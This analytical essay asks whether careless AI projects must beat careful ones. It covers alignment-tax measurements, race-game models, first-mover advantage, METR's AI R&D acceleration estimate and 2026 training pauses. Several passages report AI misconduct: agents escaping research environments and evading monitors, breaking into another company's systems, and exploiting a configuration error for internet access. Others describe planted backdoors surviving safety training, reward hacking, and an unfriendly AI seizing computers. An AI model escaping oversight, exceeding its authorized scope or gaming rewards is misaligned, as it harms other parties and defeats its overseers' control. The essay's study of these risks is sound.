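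The very large losses therefore seem to come from crude methods, and a competent developer could avoid them. Better methods need more work. Sun and colleagues used a second model to grade the answers and trained their largest model for 500 steps on 1,024 chips, which is far more computing than fifteen minutes on eight chips. They used more computing and lost less capability, which is a good trade for a developer with plenty of chips.

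### More reinforcement learning is not a higher tax

Reinforcement learning took under 2% as much computing as pretraining in 2022, and it takes far more now. Developers now use it mainly to make models more capable, so the increase doesn't mean that the alignment tax has risen sharply.

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that from 2018 to 2023 developers improved language models mostly by enlarging pretraining, then shifted toward large amounts of reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of progress in OpenAI's models, all built on the same base model, to reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing blog post and so a weak source, reports that the software company Cursor used more computing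 for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model.

It is unclear how far the share of training compute used for reinforcement learning will rise. In experiments with a tiny 20-million-parameter model, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share grew from 5% to 32% as total compute increased. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) predicts that the best share first rises and then falls. The research group Epoch AI cautions in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

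The shift affects the alignment tax in two opposite ways. Developers already have the machinery for reinforcement learning, so adding safety tasks to it should require fairly few extra resources. But training for capability can also create more harmful behavior to correct. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the test questions before its reasoning training and 60.4% afterwards. Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking produced broad misalignment in a model that had learned to cheat at coding.

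Figures for a single training run also leave out failed attempts. Epoch AI reports in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that developers use most of their research computing on work other than final training runs. If a safety method needs 50 trial runs before it works, the computing used to develop it includes all 50, though later developers can copy the result without repeating them.

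### What these prices leave out

The main objection to all these figures is that they measure the computing and performance given up to make present models behave well. Friendly AI needs goals that would stay safe in a superintelligence, and nobody has achieved that.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their approach does not directly deal with problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Leike expects the same techniques to stop working eventually, because people will struggle to judge the answers. He adds that all the work of the alignment research community could count as part of the tax on general AI. If that work takes 25 consecutive years, as in Soares's model, a 1.8% increase in the computing needed matters little.

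Still, these are the only alignment taxes anyone has measured. They are evidence against the claim that safety always makes an AI much weaker or more expensive, and they show that researchers can quickly reduce a large tax once they can measure it. They are a poor guide to the tax on a superintelligence, but there is no measured figure for that tax to support the argument that unfriendly AI would almost inevitably arrive first.

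A more relevant measurement would keep the safety standard fixed and find out how the price changes as models grow. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a way to do this. For each type of failure, the effort needed to reach a fixed target is

B(N) = aN<sup>α</sup>

where N is the size or capability of the model, and a and α are numbers to find by experiment. The effort can be training examples, computing or lost capability. If the developer's budget grows in proportion to N, safety takes a shrinking share of it when α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1. With α = 0.6, a model 1,000 times larger needs about 63 times the effort, so the share falls by a factor of 16. With α = 1.15, it needs about 2,800 times the effort, and the share nearly triples.

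Canale tried a reduced version of this on models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The computing needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size (α = −0.05), and the computing needed to correct risky stated attitudes grew slowly (α = 0.48). Both requirements grew more steeply among the larger models, with α approaching 1. The result for sycophancy was inconclusive. The study is a single-author preprint, and Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models.

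Results from small models may also be too optimistic when several types of failure are present. Suppose correcting common failures takes 1% of the budget and has α = 0.6, while correcting a rarer kind takes 0.01% and has α = 1.5. For a model 1,000 times larger, the total falls from about 1% to 0.4%, and a developer might reasonably conclude that safety needs a shrinking share of the budget as models grow. For a model a million times larger, the total is 10%, almost all of it for correcting the rarer failure.

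The most worrying result in Canale's trial concerns a backdoor, a bad behavior that the researcher planted in the models and that appears only in response to a certain trigger. When the training used the known trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behavior, but safety training without the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five model sizes. Developers may therefore spend computing on safety training and still have a dangerous model, even if the repair could take very little computing once they knew exactly what was wrong.

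In a good test of the alignment tax, researchers would therefore plant hidden goals in models of many sizes. A safety team that hadn't been told the goals would try to find and remove them, and separate auditors who knew them would check the result. The researchers would count all the computing, human work and delay, and compare each repaired model with a twin given the same capability training. They would then have each repaired model help to align its successor, since a tax that looks small for one generation could compound over several.

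In an example from Leike, an AI's work on aligning each new generation costs 1% as much as developing that generation. A 1,000% alignment tax on the AI doing this work would raise the cost to only 11% of the development cost. An AI that does safety research inside a laboratory can be much slower and more expensive than an unaligned equivalent because it doesn't have to compete for customers. The laboratory could still lose the race if the work took too long.

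## How large an advantage would have to be

A careful project loses the race only if its extra work takes longer than whatever lead it has. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say flatly that building general AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. Even if they are right, unfriendly AI would almost inevitably come first only if the difference were large. Simple arithmetic can convert extra computing into months, and months into a probability of finishing first. The figures that follow are not forecasts, but they illustrate how much an advantage of a given size would matter.

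### From computing to months

Suppose a careless project can build a superintelligence once it has a certain amount of effective compute, and a careful project needs k times as much. Both have the same effective compute at any moment, and it grows g-fold a year. The careful project then finishes later by

lag = ln k / ln g years

If better hardware and higher spending multiply physical computing by five each year, and better algorithms multiply what people can do with it by three, then g = 15. Both factors are round numbers close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimates for leading language models. At that rate, the careful path lags by about three months if it needs twice the computing, and by about ten months if it needs ten times as much. The extra 1.8% of computing that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT would correspond to a lag of two or three days.

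Estimates of algorithmic progress vary a good deal, but this has little effect on the lag. If algorithms contribute a factor of two a year instead of three, needing ten times the computation means a lag of a year. If they contribute a factor of five, the lag is between eight and nine months. A general slowdown would make more difference. At g = 3, which is roughly what would remain if physical computing stopped growing, the lag is 2.1 years.

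Faster growth in computing shortens the lag because the careful project gets the extra computing it needs sooner. This is the opposite of what Yudkowsky feared, but the formula covers only disadvantages that more computing can overcome. It leaves out serial research, which was his main worry.

### From months to probability

Nobody can predict either project's finishing date exactly. Suppose each date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year, and the two are independent. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 years, and the careless project finishes first with probability

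Φ(lag / 1.41)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its average.

| Extra computing (k) | Lag at g = 15 | Careless project first | Lag at g = 3 | Careless project first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 57% | 8 months | 67% |
| 10 times | 10 months | 73% | 2.1 years | 93% |
| 100 times | 1.7 years | 89% | 4.2 years | 99.8% |
| 540 times | 2.3 years | 95% | 5.7 years | over 99.9% |

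For unfriendly AI to have a 95% chance of arriving first, the usual reading of "almost inevitably", the lag has to be about 2.3 years. At g = 15, the careful path would have to need about 540 times as much compute as the careless one to produce that lag. At g = 3, it would have to need about 13 times as much.

A gap in serial research can be much more decisive. In the earlier example of capability and friendliness work, the five-year gap puts the careless project first more than 99.9% of the time. At g = 15, k would have to be about 760,000 to produce the same gap through computing alone. So if the inevitability argument succeeds, it is probably because some thinking can't be sped up, with the price of computing playing little part.

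The one-year standard deviation is arbitrary, and it affects the results. If each date has a standard deviation of three years instead, the probability that unfriendly AI arrives first is 88% with the five-year gap, and only 58% if friendly AI needs ten times as much computing. People who are very unsure when superintelligence will arrive can still be sure which project is ahead, but only if the same unknowns affect both projects.

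### Projects that rise and fall together

Competing laboratories buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so a surprise that delays one tends to delay the others. Luck is therefore less likely to reverse the order in which they finish. If two finishing dates each have a standard deviation of one year and a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.45 years, compared with 1.41 if the dates were independent.

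| Correlation between finishing dates | k = 2 | k = 10 | k needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 73% | 540 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 80% | 86 |
| 0.9 | 72% | 97% | 7 |

*Chance that the careless project finishes first, at g = 15.*

This is the best case for a purely computational version of the argument, since needing seven times the computing does not sound far-fetched. But correlation between the two projects' dates helps whichever project is ahead. If the careful project has a one-year head start and needs twice the computing, the careless project overtakes it 30% of the time when the dates are independent and about 5% of the time when their correlation is 0.9.

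A developer with a head start can use it to make its AI safe. A lead of h years can offset a k of g<sup>h</sup>, so a six-month lead makes up for needing nearly four times the computing at g = 15, but less than twice at g = 3. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued similarly in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead of China so that it could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes the leader would want to use its lead that way.

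A better training algorithm that everyone adopts makes the finishing dates more correlated but does not change k. A more efficient safety method lowers k, and it also reduces the number of careless rivals if some of them adopt it.

The number of rivals can matter as much as the lag. If a careful project faces m equally fast careless ones and has no lag, its chance of finishing first is 1 in m + 1. Nineteen such rivals would give unfriendly AI a 95% chance of coming first without any computational advantage. Smaller disadvantages also combine. Against four independent careless rivals, the careful project wins 20% of the time with no lag, about 15% if it needs twice as much computing as its rivals, and about 6% if it needs ten times as much.

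Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But 72 is too high a value for m in the formula, because m counts only careless projects with a real chance of finishing at about the same time, and most of those programs had far too little computing power to do so.

### A cost that returns every cycle

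So far the careful project has needed extra computing only once, on the way to a superintelligence. An AI that checks its goals at every improvement needs extra computing each time. Suppose a round of self-improvement takes a careless AI one month, and checking triples the computing each round needs. On fixed hardware, twelve rounds take the careful AI 36 months instead of 12. If a project needs three times the computing only once, and computing grows 15-fold a year, it lags by only five months.

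The two-year lag depends on the hardware staying fixed. If the AI's hardware grows fivefold a year, the careless AI needs about seven months for its twelve rounds and the careful one about thirteen. Hardware growth alone is the right comparison here, because the rounds themselves are the algorithmic progress. If the careful project can triple its chips at the start, the lag disappears. But extra hardware doesn't help if the check consists of waiting for people. If waiting triples the time needed, one year becomes three, and under the earlier assumptions a two-year lag puts the careless AI first 92% of the time.

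### Racing to the Precipice

This arithmetic treats care as all or nothing, but real developers decide how careful to be, partly by looking at their rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of that decision, which most later work on the subject either extends or disputes.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

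For example, a team with capability 1.4 that chooses a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.5. A weaker team with capability 1.0 that chooses 0.3 scores 0.7 and wins, and its AI has a 70% chance of ending in disaster.

Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster if e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

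When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). The other two cases follow the same logic but need more algebra.

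| What each team knows | Safety level in equilibrium (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ / (en) |
| Only its own capability, x | x / (en − e + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | For the leading team, its lead over the runner-up divided by e |

The size of µ shows how much skimping helps. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, while the largest possible difference in capability is µ. If µ is large, a weak team can't make up the difference by being reckless. If µ is close to 0, recklessness decides everything, and in equilibrium nobody takes any precautions. With µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

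| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except in one case. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and they are less likely to win in a large field. So at µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

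Surprisingly, teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, since projects knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be. When all capabilities are known, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But this can still be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, if enmity and µ are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% with full knowledge and 78% when each team knows only its own capability.

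If "almost inevitably" means a risk of at least 95%, two teams that hate each other as much as the model allows reach it only when µ is about 0.15 or less, or 0.10 or less if nobody knows any team's capability. Dropping all precautions would then have to be worth at least seven times the largest possible difference in capability. With five teams, it would have to be worth only about three to four times that difference. These conditions are extreme, but they can't be ruled out because nobody has measured µ for AI.

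The model also favors the careful side by assuming that the theory of friendliness already exists, so any team can build a perfectly safe AI (s = 1) if it accepts a score one point lower. If nobody knows how to reach s = 1, agreeing not to race doesn't produce friendly AI, although it may give people time to find out how.

### Adding luck

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, regard that as too strong, because research involves luck. They keep the rest of the model for two competing states but give the weaker performer some chance. If one state's score is ahead by d, it wins with probability

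1 / (1 + e<sup>−md</sup>)

where e is here the base of natural logarithms and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 5 and 88% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the leader always wins, as in the original model.

Luck usually makes the race safer, because a state has little reason to accept extra risk if cutting corners barely improves its chance of winning. As m approaches 0, both states choose full safety. The finding about information also depends on luck. In a simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6. Below that, the benefit of discovering that a rival is far behind outweighed the danger of discovering that it is close.

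Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States soon spent heavily on the project and continued despite Edward Teller's fear that a test might ignite the atmosphere. They interpret this as a race becoming more decisive. That interpretation fits the events, but the United States had also entered a world war by then, which would explain the haste just as well.

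If the pattern holds for AI, leaving precautions until late would be risky, because developers would have the strongest reason to cut corners just when the route to superintelligence had become clear.

Another extension lets the loser cause a disaster too, for instance through a dangerous test before anyone has won. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it is less cautious. With enmity at 0.9 and no information about capabilities, making both states equally responsible for overall safety reduces the safety level each chooses by up to 45%. This extension seems closer to AI development than the original rule, since the project that comes second also runs powerful systems during the race.

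Emery-Xu and colleagues list several limits of their model. In the model, safety always reduces performance at the same rate, everyone knows how well each precaution works, and decisiveness stays fixed during a race. States also can't choose to spy, disclose their progress or stay out of the race.

Whether the trailing team is the dangerous one depends on the model. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing team is not very capable, that team won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points the other way, toward the original model's result that weaker teams take the risks when information is private, though an idealized game is weak evidence about laboratories.

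### More rivals, more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources toward speed, so general AI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving general AI as long as the number of firms is below a critical level. When there are more firms than that, a firm expects achieving general AI to do more harm than good but races anyway. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

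In this model, giving every firm more resources, such as computing power, always speeds up the race, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Extra resources can lower the risk when there are few firms, because developers can increase both safety and speed, but they raise it when there are many. More computing power therefore doesn't consistently favor careless developers.

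Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, question how race models value disaster. Armstrong and colleagues never let a disaster be worse than losing to a hated rival. Roussel and colleagues let it cost far more than victory is worth, which seems right if it means extinction. Two states each choose to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. Depending on how they see the stakes, there are four possible results:

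- Both pause, because the danger outweighs anything they could win.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe.
- Both would rather pause together than race together, but each needs to trust the other.
- The leader pauses, and the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The last of these is closest to the inevitability argument, since one careful leader isn't enough. But the model can't show that a race almost always ends badly, because the 15% risk from racing is an input, which Roussel and colleagues took from surveys of researchers whose answers varied widely. If the true figure were 90%, a state that understood the danger would pause in more situations, but the odds would be much worse if it didn't pause.

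### Races in which rivals can respond

In the original model, each team chooses its safety level once. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh point out that this doesn't allow a firm to slow down, see whether its rival does the same, and respond. They have built two models that allow this.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research. The risk grows with the gap, except in the simplest version of the model, where it is constant. Suppose, in that version, that profits grow 20% a year if both firms race and 10% a year if both keep pace with safety research. Keeping pace is then better for both firms if racing carries a risk of disaster above 10% a year.

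Racing is the stable outcome for AI firms when the risk is low, and pacing is the stable outcome when it is high. In between, both are stable, and two firms that would prefer to pace can go on racing because each expects the other to. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing can remain stable even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms hide their latest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

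This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information increases the danger. The results differ because firms can use the information differently. A firm that chooses only once has a reason to cut corners when it learns that a rival is close, while a firm in a long contest can see a rival slow down, which gives it a reason to slow down too.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has the most pessimistic result. In its model, stopping is permanent and only further development carries risk. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, they stop no later than when the yearly risk of disaster equals the yearly growth in profit that a firm could expect from continuing alone. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing forever can become stable, and disaster is then certain. The same happens if each firm thinks it too likely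 that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

In one formal model, disaster is inevitable, but not because of computing power. The two firms have the same technology, neither has found a careless method that needs less computing power, and both would stop if they could count on each other to do the same.

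## Whether being first decides the outcome, and whether developers can hold back

If the first superintelligence can stop every later one, a single careless project could decide the outcome by finishing first. If others can catch up, friendly systems strong enough to contain an unfriendly AI might appear a few months after it. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated which is more likely in a series of blog posts in late 2008, and people who write about the subject still tend to side with one or the other.

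### Can one small project outrun the world?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Hanson opens it with an imaginary company called UberTool, which improves a set of tools, uses them to make further improvements, and keeps the results to itself. It plans to continue until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of success. He accepts that groups of tools sometimes improve each other quickly, but thinks such bursts usually run out, and he counts only three in history that had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

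The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood what was coming long before almost anyone else and used its own inventions every day, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even visiting the future to see a modern computer would have saved it, because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If AI is similar, a project that works in isolation misses most of the improvements it needs.

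Yudkowsky had different precedents in mind, such as the human brain, which is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet humans run the planet. He thought this case differed from Engelbart's mainly in what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools made his programmers somewhat more productive but did not change their brains, whereas an AI that redesigns AI improves the designer itself.

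Hanson also listed the conditions that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead. Leads grow when past success makes the next success easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when competitors buy from each other, share standards and can see what the others are doing. He noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while the winners in farming and industry had much smaller leads. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases.

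Yudkowsky accepted the list and added some conditions of his own. One was exclusivity: many people can use the same good design, but an AI that takes over badly defended computers on the internet can then defend them against other AIs. This sounds less remote now that AI agents have reached the internet without permission, though that is still far from holding a large part of it against everyone else. In autumn 2026, OpenAI set teams of its agents to escape from its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some of them moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

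Developments since 2008 support parts of both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions. Progress has come from many laboratories borrowing from each other, as Hanson expected. But the most useful systems are general ones that now help to build their successors, which is closer to what Yudkowsky described than to a world of specialized tools.

### How much of a lead is enough

A decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead that lets its holder dominate the world, takes much more than the best product or even the best weapon. The United States was the only country with nuclear bombs from 1945 to 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. American leaders chose not to try to prevent this by force. Any developer with a year's lead in AI would likewise have to choose among sabotaging its rivals, threatening them, sharing the technology, and making money until they caught up. An unfriendly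 AI might be more willing to sabotage or threaten its rivals, but it would still need the means to do so.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that being first usually matters little. Edison's early success with electricity made him rich but did not make his descendants rulers, and every developed country now has electric light. Alexander treats nuclear weapons as an exception because a country that is behind has no bomb at all, rather than a slightly weaker one. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where a country two years behind has somewhat worse machines. The exception would be a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a country six months behind finds that its rival already has fusion power and starships.

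If the capability of AI, however measured, doubles every d months, a project that is L months ahead is 2<sup>L/d</sup> times as capable as its rival. The faster capability doubles, the larger the advantage from the same lead.

| Time for capability to double | Advantage of a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times |

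The same three-month lead could therefore bring a small commercial advantage or a complete victory. Alexander is skeptical of a fast takeoff as long as computing power is often the scarce resource. He adds that anyone who expects one should be very worried about safety, since nobody could correct the AI at one level before it reached the next. A fast takeoff would therefore make the first project's lead decisive and also make the first AI more likely to be unfriendly. If progress is slow, a careless project may well finish first, but it would gain much less from doing so.

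### Stealing the other side's strategy

Suppose an unfriendly AI comes first but does not win immediately. In 2019, Paul Christiano proposed the strategy-stealing assumption: for any strategy an unfriendly AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with friendly AIs can use a similar one and gain influence in proportion to the resources they start with. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes show that an opponent has no winning strategy because the player could have used it too.

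If unfriendly AIs control 1% of the world's resources and people with friendly AIs control 99%, and both invest equally well, the shares stay at 1% and 99%. If the unfriendly AIs start building factories in space, the friendly ones can build 99 times as many. People would lose a small share of the future's resources but keep the rest. Under this assumption, the order of arrival matters only if it changes the share of resources each side has when the growth begins.

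The assumption can fail in several ways, some of which Christiano raised himself. Most obviously, people need friendly AIs about as capable as the unfriendly ones, so the assumption doesn't help until someone can align AIs while keeping them competitive. Some strategies also work for only one side. For example, an unfriendly AI can gain from releasing an engineered virus because it can't be infected, but people gain nothing by releasing another. People are also easier to threaten, because they care about staying alive and an AI with a simple goal might not, and they may be easier to persuade to hand over what they own. Finally, copying a strategy takes time, so it can work if an advantage builds up over years but not if the winner needs only a week.

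Strategy-stealing is therefore a reason to doubt that being first is enough, but the argument is strongest if friendly AI arrives only slightly later. If it arrives decades later, as it would in Soares's simple model of alignment research, there would be no friendly AI in the meantime to copy the unfriendly AI's strategy.

### How close the leaders are

On the public evidence, the leading developers are close together. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as writing in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Several Chinese developers let anyone download their best models, so the gap with China also gives a rough idea of how far open models trail. Amodei was explaining why a six-week delay was a sacrifice,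 which gave him a reason to make the gaps sound small. But the gaps he described fit Hanson's picture of competitors who learn from each other.

Released models may not show the real gap, though. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic trained three models that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If a company keeps its best system for its own research, outsiders, including its rivals, will misjudge its lead.

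Information may also be leaking less. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially foolish and would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. The second reason is a reasonable safety concern, but this kind of secrecy is also on Hanson's list of things that let one competitor pull away from the others, and it makes it harder for outsiders to know whether one has.

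### Research that speeds itself up

The case for a runaway leader depends on recursivity, and METR's assessment is the best public attempt to measure it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data.

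METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that about 80% of it came from the use of AI. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is more than the 1.35 times implied by the share of research Claude leads.

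Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to twelve times as productive. METR gave these estimates very little weight because the employees answered without much thought and because a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as one person's productivity does. Researchers still used the models mainly as assistants.

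Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

A doubling is compatible with very different futures. Suppose the company has just made two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in one year:

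- If its speed stays at twice the old rate, it makes another two years' worth every year, and a three-month lead remains a modest one.
- If each further two years' worth raises its speed by the same amount, from 2 to 3 to 4 times the old rate, the next three steps take a year, eight months and six months. Progress keeps accelerating but never runs away in a finite time.
- If each step doubles its speed, they take a year, six months, three months and so on, and the entire infinite series fits inside two years.

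One year of data is not enough to distinguish these. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had no confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

A leader pulls away only if its rivals don't accelerate as much. Bot Mutiny, a minor news site, reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. If both figures are right and everyone started from the same rate, Anthropic would gain half a year's progress at the old rate on the field each year, which the others would need about four months to make up. But METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The figures are weak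 evidence that one developer will pull away, but better evidence that the whole field has sped up, which leaves less time for safety research whoever is ahead.

### Whether the leader has to keep running

The inevitability argument also assumes that nobody with a lead will give any of it up. Anthropic, which was founded by people worried about AI, seemed to confirm this in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

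In July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, described the same pressure in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." Because the tools for slowing down did not exist, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them, but did not ask anyone to slow down.

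Amodei went further on September 12 with an essay calling on the industry to pace itself. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span. President Trump and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, rejected the idea. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and a White House that did not want to lose its edge over China.

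The administration has repeatedly raised that last concern. Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Defense Secretary Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. Lawfare quotes both. Hegseth's claim is nearly the same as premise 6.

Developers did stop some things in 2026, however.

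| Developer | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models | Two weeks | Its agents had broken into another company's systems in July |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests |
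| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | The company wanted better security and alignment first |

OpenAI's training pauses were reactions to its own agents' misbehavior, and it resumed after making repairs. No accident forced Anthropic's delay. Amodei says in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. He also says that stopping AI development altogether would be infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

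According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety, security and related teams, and more than 100 other employees were making the same move. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei conceded that this research would make up for some of the lost time.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's newsletter, is skeptical of Anthropic's delay because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two models on November 9, ten days before it went public. Even so, the critic believes there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October, where a false statement carries legal risk.

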